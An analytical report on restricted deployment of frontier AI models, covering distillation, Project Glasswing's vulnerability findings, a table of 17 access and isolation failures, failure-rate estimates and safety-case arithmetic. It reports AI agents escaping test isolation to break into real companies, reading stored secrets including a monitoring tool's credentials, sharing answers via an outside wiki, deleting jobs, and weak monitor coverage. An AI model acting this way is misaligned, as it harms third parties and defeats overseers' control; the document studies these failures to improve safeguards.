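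On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cited a US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

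How much restriction delays rivals depends on how they catch up. If they mainly use distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers, restriction should slow them considerably, because a rival would find it hard to collect millions of answers from a model with a few hundred closely watched customers. If their own research and computing power matter more, they will catch up at nearly the same speed whoever can use the model.

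Kimi K3 is weak evidence that distillation matters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at exploits, and noted that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If K3 was trained on answers from a public model with safeguards against exploit writing, it could have picked up general skills but not that one. But Moonshot may have just trained K3 less on cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 also showed the opposite pattern in CAISI's tests, lagging less in cyber ability than overall.

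The distillation cases Anthropic has described, such as the failed attempt on Fable 5 by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), involve its public models. Anthropic has reported no distillation of Mythos, though the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April had the opportunity. Limiting access appears to make distillation harder, but rivals still have plenty to copy if a developer restricts one model while selling a slightly weaker one to the public.

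### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

The best evidence of what defenders do with a head start comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners use Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

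Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. This is plausible only if the other partners found flaws at a similar rate, and partners that found more flaws may have been more likely to answer.

The October count did not show how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed, but individual companies patched quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The public figures may therefore omit the programme's largest benefit.

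The public record is much better for open-source software. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they have to check and fix whatever Anthropic reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
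| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the programme's record a "staggering failure", citing only 217 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took that number from a status label in Anthropic's list of findings. Cornelißen traced the difference between that number and a larger count to fixes that maintainers had released but that lacked the label in the list. The larger count is the better measure of repair, but it is still only 12% of the reported flaws.

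In early September, Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that about 2,560 of the 26,153 findings to date (9.8%) had reached a maintainer. Roughly half of the reports in the November total had therefore been sent to maintainers in the previous two months. But even if every patch was for one of the older reports, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of those.

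Patching is also slow compared with the backlog. Anthropic counted 421 patched flaws in early September and 629 on 2 November. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

Some of those reports don't need a patch. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, and rated six as low severity. The other nine were awaiting assessment. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than one would expect from its size, but the same volunteers spend time sorting the serious reports from the rest.

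Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases that were still open. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them can raise the share that gets fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws that checks every finding and sends maintainers reproducible evidence. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. This approach limits how many flaws anyone can report, but when reports are unchecked, maintainers have to do the same work themselves.

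VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders had fixed the flaws in time. Eighteen others had already been patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had found them while Anthropic's findings were waiting to be reported, and an attacker could do the same.

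### What a head start is worth

The value of a lead depends on how long the defensive work takes:

> **Share of defensive work completed before the capability spreads ≤ L ÷ T**

Here L is the lead in months, and T is the number of months the whole task takes. The formula applies when T is at least L and work proceeds at a steady pace. If L is longer than T, defenders can finish the whole task.

Suppose open models will catch up in six months, and a company needs nine months to find its serious flaws, repair them and get customers to install the updates. The company can complete at most 67% of the work in time. If it joins the programme two months late, it has four months left and can complete at most 44%. A volunteer project that needs three years can complete at most 17%, even if it starts on the first day.

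Halving the time a task takes helps as much as doubling the lead. If the volunteer project needed 18 months instead of 36, it could complete 33% of its work during a six-month lead, the same share as if it still needed 36 months but rivals took a year to catch up. A developer has little control over rivals, but it can pay for security reviewers and help maintainers write patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations to open-source security groups. Credits pay for more use of the model, which will help much less if there are too few people to check its work.

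In cybersecurity, a head start can still benefit defenders after the lead ends. Once users have installed a patch, even a much stronger model cannot exploit that flaw on their machines. Defenders who repair the most dangerous flaws first also remove a disproportionate share of the risk early. But until users install a patch, it can help attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Anthropic's count does not show how many users have installed the 629 fixes. New code also brings new flaws, and stronger models will find some existing flaws that Mythos missed.

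Defenders have fewer ways to remove the danger in biology. They can't immunise people against every pathogen that a model might help someone make, and a vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was exceptionally fast, and it still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. With a six-month lead, the formula would allow up to 55% of that work, but the vaccine would protect nobody until it was finished. Defenders would also need to know in advance which pathogen to prepare for.

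Some general measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and cleaning indoor air, would help against many pathogens. A delay would give people time to work on these measures, but introducing them widely takes a long time, and they would not remove the threat the way a software patch does. Restricting a biological capability therefore mostly postpones the risk. Keeping a dangerous capability out of public hands for six months is valuable, but a safety case should not assume that the world will be much safer afterward.

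### Defenders outside the programme

Restriction also withholds the model from defenders the developer has not chosen, so they get no head start. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading US models made them decline to help.

Z.ai used this argument when it launched GLM-5.3 in August. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai thinks advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, rather than to a limited number of closed-model users. Z.ai benefits commercially if people adopt its models. It also admitted that it could not control how anyone modified or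 used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also thinks openness helps defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop many others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, called this overstated and argued that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The slow repair of open-source software supports this objection, since giving more people a model that finds flaws does not give maintainers more time to fix them.

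Wider access works better when the people who find the flaws can also fix them. Companies using Claude Security, a tool then based on the public model Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies repairing their own code instead of going through volunteer maintainers. The flaws may have been less serious than those found with Mythos, but the patches are good evidence that defenders outside a small partner group can use such tools productively.

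In August, Anthropic announced a way for more defenders to benefit from Mythos 5's cyber abilities without making the model available to people who might misuse it. This could help more organisations repair their software while keeping exploit writing restricted. But the announcement came about four months after Glasswing launched, and by AISI's estimate of the usual lag, more than half of the head start was gone.

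## What the incident record says about failure rates

A head start is useful only while the restriction holds, so a developer that claims credit for restricting deployment needs to estimate how often such restrictions fail. The main evidence is the failures that have become public, and the table compares 17 of them. "Time open" runs from the start of a failure until somebody repaired, noticed or publicised it.

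| Incident | Barrier that failed | Time open | How it came to light | Could the developer withdraw access? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI weights, 2022 | Company's own security | Permanent | Files posted online | No | Hobbyists reused the model |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Approved recipients | Permanent | Files posted online | No | Nothing serious known |
| Miqu weights, 2024 | Early-access customer | Permanent | Files posted online | No | Nothing serious known |
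| Storm-2139, 2024 | Customers' keys | Start unknown | Microsoft found it | Yes | Thousands of harmful images |
| xAI staff key, 2025 | Secrecy of the key | At least 59 days | Outside security company | Yes | None known |
| xAI key from a government employee, 2025 | Secrecy of the key | Unknown | Journalist | Yes | None known |
| Mythos Preview forum group, 2026 | Check on which models a contractor could use | At least 14 days | Journalist | Yes | None known |
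| Mythos Preview contractor key, 2026 | Controls on a feedback platform | Several weeks | Outside tip | Yes | None found |
| Missing classifiers at Anthropic, 2025–26 | Blocking and logging | 11 months | Anthropic found it | Yes | None found |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, 2026 | Test isolation | 54 days | Victim noticed first | Yes | Break-ins at several services |
| Anthropic's first three test cases, 2026 | Test isolation | Up to 3 months | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Yes | Break-ins at three organisations |
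| Anthropic's fourth test case, 2026 | Test isolation | About 7 months | Preparation for an outside investigation | Yes | Break-in, one person's data read |
| Google's Gemini tests, 2026 | Test isolation | Unknown | Journalist | Yes | Break-ins at three companies |
| Meta's test, 2026 | Test isolation | Unknown | Journalist | Yes | Break-in at one company |
| UK AI Security Institute test, 2026 | Limits on what models could attack | About 3 days | Evaluator running the test | Yes | Attempted attacks on real targets |
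| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, 2026 | Sandbox restrictions | Unknown | Outside researchers | Yes | About 18,000 posts on someone else's site |
| Unmonitored agents at Anthropic, 2026 | Permission checks and monitoring | Unknown | Staff noticed the damage | Yes | Many deleted computing jobs |

The Google case resembles Anthropic's. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the evaluator Irregular had apparently misconfigured the test, and that Gemini reportedly took no information. The Information first reported the Meta incident, according to a Reuters report cited in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). In the wiki case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, agents used a little-known public site to share answers during a research task.

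### Who notices a failure

Developers rarely uncovered these failures on their own. Whoever posted the files revealed the three weight leaks. Of the other 14 cases, journalists revealed four and other outsiders five. Anthropic found two more after another company's disclosure or an outside investigation prompted it to review its records. Developers found the remaining three with no known outside prompt, though in one of those the agents had already deleted the jobs.

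This tally shows how each case came to light, not necessarily who knew about it first. Google's tests went wrong in May, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused the company of keeping quiet for months. Even so, the pattern weakens any safety case that assumes a developer will promptly notice an intruder.

Detecting a failure is also not enough if nobody acts to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about a month after OpenAI's staff first saw models reaching the internet, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The company did not understand what was happening for another 22 days, after a second alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents had meanwhile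 read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that raised the June alert. The xAI employee likewise had a warning for two months. A developer should therefore measure the time from the start of a failure to the end of access, not just the time to the first alert.

Developers could withdraw access in every case except the three weight leaks. The most serious known harm came from resold keys and from models acting on their own. No intruder is known to have done serious harm with a restricted model, though the known intruders had mostly harmless aims.

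### Why the count is not a rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Outsiders have an incomplete count of the failures and an even worse count of the opportunities.

#### Failures nobody detected

Anthropic's monitoring shows how easily a failure can stay hidden. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its test incidents all occurred in a type of internal traffic of which its main monitor checked only 0.2%. If an incident involved 100 requests and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance that it would see any of them is:

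> **1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 0.18**

The monitor would still have to detect the problem. A second stage filters out false alarms before staff review about 50 cases a week, but thezvi noted that in two instances it had discarded most of the true alarms.

Planting secrets can reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake credentials. Strangers visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to BagheeraAltered's *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026). Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers and of unauthorised access to customers' prompts. This is weak evidence about restricted models, but a developer could plant similar traps in its own programme and count how many are triggered.

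#### Failures nobody disclosed

Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, until September, Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. Its record had appeared clean for months after a lapse in May. Even candid companies withhold information. When Anthropic asked Claude to review its August Risk Report, Claude objected that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment.

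Companies' reports to investors do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures. One quarterly filing it covers, from April 2026, warns that AI tools could expose the company's model weights and that its precautions "will not provide absolute security". Readers cannot tell from a warning like this whether a loss has happened.

Uneven disclosure also makes companies hard to compare. Six of the 17 rows concern Anthropic alone, and three of those (the contractor key, the missing classifiers and the unmonitored agents) became public through a report that the company chose to make detailed. A developer that published nothing would look safer in the table even if it was not.

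#### Counting the same failure differently

Several rows may share one cause. Anthropic's four test cases and Google's all arose in Irregular's environments, and OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) also links OpenAI and Meta to a faulty set-up at the same firm. Counting these as independent failures by separate developers would overstate the evidence. Shared software creates the same problem. In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to AI models, and collected credentials from thousands of organisations, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026).

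Incident counts also depend on how a database defines an incident. The OECD's public monitor classed Anthropic's August report as a "hazard" rather than an "incident", on the grounds that no harm had occurred. The monitor's summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, mentions neither the missing classifiers nor the contractor key. Anyone counting incidents in that database would miss both.

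A failure rate can depend heavily on which runs are counted. The UK institute ran one challenge 122 times, with safeguards off and internet access allowed, and models took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second. Both rates are correct, but the UK institute tested a single task that was especially likely to prompt such action, while Anthropic reviewed a large mixture of tasks, most of which gave a model little reason to attack anyone.

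The weight leaks of 2022 to 2024 do not belong in a rate for the guarded servers of 2026 at all.

### An upper limit when no theft is known

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This holds for the leading developers but not for all smaller ones, since intruders stole NovelAI's model.

A count of zero does not mean a rate of zero. Suppose thefts happen at random at an average rate of *r* per developer-year, where a developer-year is one company guarding its weights for one year. The chance of seeing none in *n* developer-years is e^(−rn). The highest rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for *r* gives ln(20) ÷ n, which is almost exactly:

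> **Upper limit on the yearly rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

With no thefts in 30 developer-years, the upper limit is 10% a year. If only a share *q* of thefts ever becomes known, the known thefts occur at the lower rate *qr*, and the limit becomes:

> **Upper limit on the yearly rate ≈ 3 ÷ (q × n)**

If half of all thefts stay secret, 30 quiet years allow a rate of up to 20%.

The actual record is shorter than 30 years. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have guarded valuable closed models since at least the start of 2023, which adds up to nine developer-years by the end of 2025. Including other companies would lengthen the record, but mostly with models that fewer thieves wanted to steal.

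| Record with no known theft | All thefts become known | Half become known | One in ten becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 developer-years | 0.33 a year | 0.67 a year | 3.3 a year |
| 30 developer-years | 0.10 a year | 0.20 a year | 1.0 a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But even if every theft becomes public, nine years without a known theft are too few to show that the yearly risk is below a third. For intelligence agencies, the relevant limit is the one in the last column, more than three thefts per developer per year, so the clean record is almost no evidence of how often they steal. The record is much better evidence about thieves who publish what they take.

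### An estimate from a few restricted releases

Outsiders have reached restricted models through developers' servers, but the small number of releases makes the rate of access failures hard to estimate. One failure in five releases is a raw rate of 20%, and a second failure among the five would double it.

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a steadier estimate. It starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the record. With *k* failures among *n* releases, the chance that the next release fails is:

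> **(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

The rule adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. One failure in five releases gives 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. With no releases, the rule gives 50%, and as releases accumulate, its estimate approaches the raw failure rate.

At least seven models count as restricted releases through an API in 2026: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 (including its later versions), GPT-Rosalind, GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 during its preview for organisations approved by the US government. Outsiders or unapproved contractors are known to have gained access to one of them, Mythos Preview. That counts as one failed release out of seven, whether it happened once or twice, so the rule gives 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. Other reasonable ways of counting give higher figures.

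| Way of counting | Failures | Releases | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted models on the developer's servers | 1 | 7 | 22% |
| The same, plus Daybreak Blue, with its faulty identity checks as a failure | 2 | 8 | 30% |
| Access programmes instead of models | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| Weights sent to approved recipients (GPT-2, LLaMA and Miqu) | 2 | 3 | 60% |

The first row is the fairest starting point for a model like Mythos 5, but its estimate is very uncertain. Under the rule's assumptions, there is a 95% chance the true figure lies between 3% and 53%. One undiscovered failure among the other six models would raise the estimate from 22% to 33%.

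The rule also ignores differences between the releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only in November, so outsiders have had a month to find a way in, whereas Mythos Preview had been available since April. Some of the models share a company, a login system and a vetting process, so the seven releases amount to fewer than seven independent tests. The 22% figure is the chance that somebody gets in at some point, not a yearly rate or the chance of serious harm. A developer with better controls than Anthropic had in April could argue for a lower number, but it would have to show which controls would have stopped the known failures.

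### What experts and other industries can add

Expert judgement could make up for a short record. RAND's experts rated how feasible each kind of attack on model weights was, but these ratings don't give the yearly probability of an attack, because a state may never try an attack it could easily carry out.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is a closer model for such a forecast. It used a Delphi panel, in which experts make estimates, compare reasons and revise. The panel considered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and broke the risk into parts such as how many attacks each attacker attempts a year. Some experts expected AI to increase attempts by automating the technical work, while others doubted that gangs would want the extra attention. Forecasters of weight theft would face the same disagreement, because they have to predict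 what attackers will choose to do as well as what they can do.

Expert estimates can also vary widely. In its August report, Anthropic discussed estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons ranging from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. Thezvi thought even the upper figure was too low. A forecast of weight theft with a similar spread would not settle much, but it would reveal the assumptions behind a developer's confidence.

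Organisations outside AI have guarded small, valuable secrets for much longer. In 2016 an employee stole the CIA's hacking tools. The agency learned of it about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing them, and an internal review concluded that it might still not have known if the thief had passed them quietly to another state. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The US State Department noticed the intrusion, and a government review the following year found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Both the CIA and Microsoft learned of the breach from outside, and both cases support a low value of *q* for thefts by states.

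We can roughly estimate a failure rate for certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites and must keep their signing keys from attackers. The Dutch company DigiNotar lost control of its signing systems in 2011 and went bankrupt within weeks. If we assume that 50 such companies operated for 20 years and that DigiNotar's was the only takeover of that kind, the rate would be one in 1,000 company-years, or 0.1% a year. Lesser breaches were more common. This figure is a poor guide for AI developers, because a signing key can stay inside one tamper-resistant device, while model weights have to be loaded onto many chips to be used.

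General breach statistics are less helpful. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites an IBM finding that incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches. This share could rise even if fewer companies were breached. It also covers both customer-service chatbots and models that developers consider too dangerous to release.

### What incident-reporting laws will add

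New laws will improve the count of severe failures more than the count of ordinary ones. Under California's SB 53, developers must report loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, only if somebody dies or is hurt, and none of the 17 incidents is known to have met that condition. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which might include a few of the test incidents. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information, so readers will learn roughly how many serious incidents occurred but not which restriction failed.

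New York's RAISE Act takes effect too late to add to the 2026 record. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same event in both states, and if the published figures are anonymous, adding the two states' totals could count that event twice.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As The Next Web pointed out, this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in never reached the market. A model supplied to partners in Europe would probably be covered, but one kept for internal use might not be. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a more useful duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of them, whether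 or not anyone has been hurt. The reports go to the AI Office and not to the public.

Reporting of near misses will mostly remain voluntary. OpenAI said in September that developers had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training and testing, and that it was working on one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a shared body that would collect reports of incidents and near misses in a common format. Such a body would help most with failures like the xAI keys, where a restriction could be bypassed for weeks but apparently nobody took advantage.

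None of the three laws will provide the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Outsiders would need to know how many restricted releases each developer had made, how long they lasted, and how many organisations and accounts had access. To estimate the share of failures that go unnoticed, they would also need the results of drills in which testers posed as intruders. Developers already hold most of the release and access figures and could publish them without helping attackers.

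## How a safety case should discount restriction

An estimate of how often restriction fails can affect a developer's decision only if it is part of the argument for using the model. Developers usually make that argument in a safety case, a format that the aerospace, nuclear and car industries used long before AI developers did, as Feakins notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case has one main claim, divided into smaller claims that somebody can check, with the evidence and doubts set out for each.

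In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability and argues that safeguards will prevent the harm. A company that restricts a model because it is dangerous has given up the inability argument, so its case depends on how well the safeguards work.

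### From the main claim to the evidence

A useful main claim specifies the users, the period and the most harm the developer will accept. For example, a company might claim that giving a model to 200 named organisations for four months will add no more than a stated amount of expected harm.

Developers are weakest on the last of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Without a defined limit, nobody can tell whether even a large reduction in risk is sufficient.

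The four parts of a restricted model's risk supply the smaller claims.

| Part of the risk | Claim to support | Useful evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by approved users | Few will attempt serious misuse, and staff will stop them early | User counts, misuse found, drills | Too few users to show a low rate |
| Misuse after unauthorised access | Outsiders rarely get in and don't stay long | Break-in tests with real keys, time to detection | Intruders nobody noticed |
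| Misuse of stolen weights | Named classes of attacker cannot copy the weights | Security tests, number of copies | States and insiders |
| Harm from the model's own actions | The model stays within its permissions | Isolation tests, live monitoring | Rare behaviour that tests miss |

Anthropic made roughly this argument about biological weapons in its February 2026 Risk Report. It considered an attacker who becomes a trusted customer or steals a trusted customer's API key, one who steals the model weights, and one who uses weights that someone else has stolen and shared. It judged the trusted-customer route "unlikely, though not implausible", citing its vetting and monitoring of those customers, the security it required of them, and its searches for leaked keys.

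One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users without the classifiers, and a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to serve any number of US government users with secret or top-secret clearance on isolated networks. The report gave no estimate of how many of these people might misuse the model or how often a key might leak, so readers could not check the argument's conclusion.

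### A published case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add the missing numbers. Its example involves an AI assistant that the public uses through an API, and an attacker with little expertise and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping such novices, that its safeguards keep that risk below a threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

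To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. It then estimates the risk:

> **Expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance that an attempt succeeds**

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep going, and safeguards use up some of that time. Suppose a novice using a model without safeguards would have a 5% chance of success after 20 days, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days. The novice would then need 60 days to reach 5%, and many people would give up sooner. The developer repeats this calculation for every length of attempt and subtracts the harm that novices would do without the assistant.

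Restriction changes different parts of this calculation for different people. Vetting lowers the number of attempts. But safeguards barely slow an approved user whose classifiers are off, and a thief with the weights can remove them altogether, so the difficulty a red team has in bypassing the public version's safeguards is no evidence about either. The developer could measure the time an outsider needs to obtain a key and add it to the calculation.

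Clymer and colleagues do something similar for banned accounts. A separate red team tries to evade the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods that testers cannot use, and the developer adds the adjusted time to the main result. A trusted-access programme could test its own vetting the same way.

However, the example relies on access limits in its argument that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That judgement is plausible for a novice working alone, but a state or an insider could steal the weights, and a novice could use them once they were public. Safeguards can also fail without an outsider, as with the setting that turned off both blocking and logging at Anthropic.

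The timing is optimistic too. The developer has a month to bring the risk down after identifying a problem, a period Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. In their simulation, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a month was enough. But the month starts only when staff notice the problem, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice. Clymer and colleagues also warn that their method is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm. It therefore suits pathogens better than cyberattacks, which are the main reason for restricting Mythos.

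In the example, the developer restricts access as a last resort if it cannot repair the safeguards in time. A developer whose model is already restricted has already taken most of that step, and can only shorten the list of users or switch the model off.

### A worked discount

Comparing total risk with and without restriction gives an estimate of its value. The figures in this illustration are invented. Misuse under general release through an API counts as 1, and every other figure is a share of that.

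Stolen weights add 0.05 in either case, because the developer stores the same weights whoever its customers are. Under restriction, approved users add 0.02. People with unauthorised access add another 0.02. That figure would follow if outsiders had a 22% chance of getting in, which is roughly what the 2026 record suggests, and then did 9% as much harm as the public. Harm from the model's own actions is zero for now.

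| Part of the risk | General release | Restricted | Restricted, with looser safeguards for approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public or approved users | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Misuse after unauthorised access | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Misuse of stolen weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Reduction | None | About 12-fold | About 6-fold |

Restriction removes 91% of the risk if approved users have the same safeguards as the public. If looser safeguards make the risk from approved users five times as large, it removes 84%. Intruders may also benefit from the looser safeguards, since they use approved accounts. If the risk from intruders grows fivefold too, restriction removes only about 75%.

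Even if no approved user misused the model and no intruder got in through the access controls, the 0.05 from stolen weights would remain, so restriction could reduce the total at most 21-fold (1.05 ÷ 0.05).

Real estimates of rare events can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so each figure is worth changing by that much to see which matters most. The starting point is the 12-fold reduction.

| Figure changed | Reduction if it is a tenth as large | Reduction if it is ten times as large |
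|---|---|---|
| Misuse by approved users (0.02) | 15-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Misuse after unauthorised access (0.02) | 15-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Misuse of stolen weights (0.05) | 22-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Misuse under general release (1) | 1.7-fold | 112-fold |

The result depends most on how dangerous general release would have been. A developer can make restriction look very effective by comparing it with a public release that has weak safeguards. If classifiers on the public version would stop 90% of misuse, general release totals 0.15, which is less than the 0.17 for a restricted model with looser safeguards, so restriction would have made things worse. A safety case should therefore specify the alternative to which it compares restriction.

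At first, theft matters most because it makes up more than half of the 0.09 that remains under restriction. Once approved users have looser safeguards, they account for 59% of the total, and the developer would do better to work on vetting and monitoring them.

Risk from the model's own actions lowers the credit for restriction further. If those actions add 0.05 to the risk whether or not the model is restricted, the 12-fold reduction becomes 7.9-fold. The absolute reduction in risk is unchanged, but limits on users can't reduce as much of the risk that remains.

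### Barriers that fail together

A developer usually has more than one safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks requests and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Joint failure is more likely if one fault can disable several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with a beta factor, the share β of each barrier's failures that disable the other as well. If each barrier fails with probability *p*, then:

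> **Chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

If each of two barriers has a 10% failure rate and a fifth of those failures are shared, the chance that both fail is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%. Three quarters of that comes from the shared faults. Reducing the shared portion from a fifth to a twentieth would lower the figure to 1.4%, while adding a third barrier with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2.1%.

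In the worked example, suppose that a failure of both barriers leaves the restricted model as exposed as a general release. The expected total then rises from 0.09 to about 0.10 if the barriers are independent. If they share failures, it rises to 0.115, and the reduction falls from 12-fold to 9-fold.

A 10% failure rate is plausible. Anthropic once expected highly effective public jailbreaks for its classifiers to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. By February 2026 it knew of none in more than six months, so the true rate may have been much lower. It planned to treat classifier outages as somewhat worse than periods with such a jailbreak, and expected outages to be rare. It had also put less effort into checking conversations after the fact because it had not found the results useful enough, which left fewer ways to notice if the live classifiers stopped working.

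Restricted programmes have many possible shared faults. One login system may control both access and the records of access, or one administrator may be able to approve a user and silence an alert about them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that attacks on the systems used to demonstrate safety can themselves create risk. An intruder who can edit the logs defeats the monitoring and corrupts the evidence for the next safety case.

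In August 2026, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. This kind of fix is promising because it removes a shared cause of failure.

### Limits on credit in other industries

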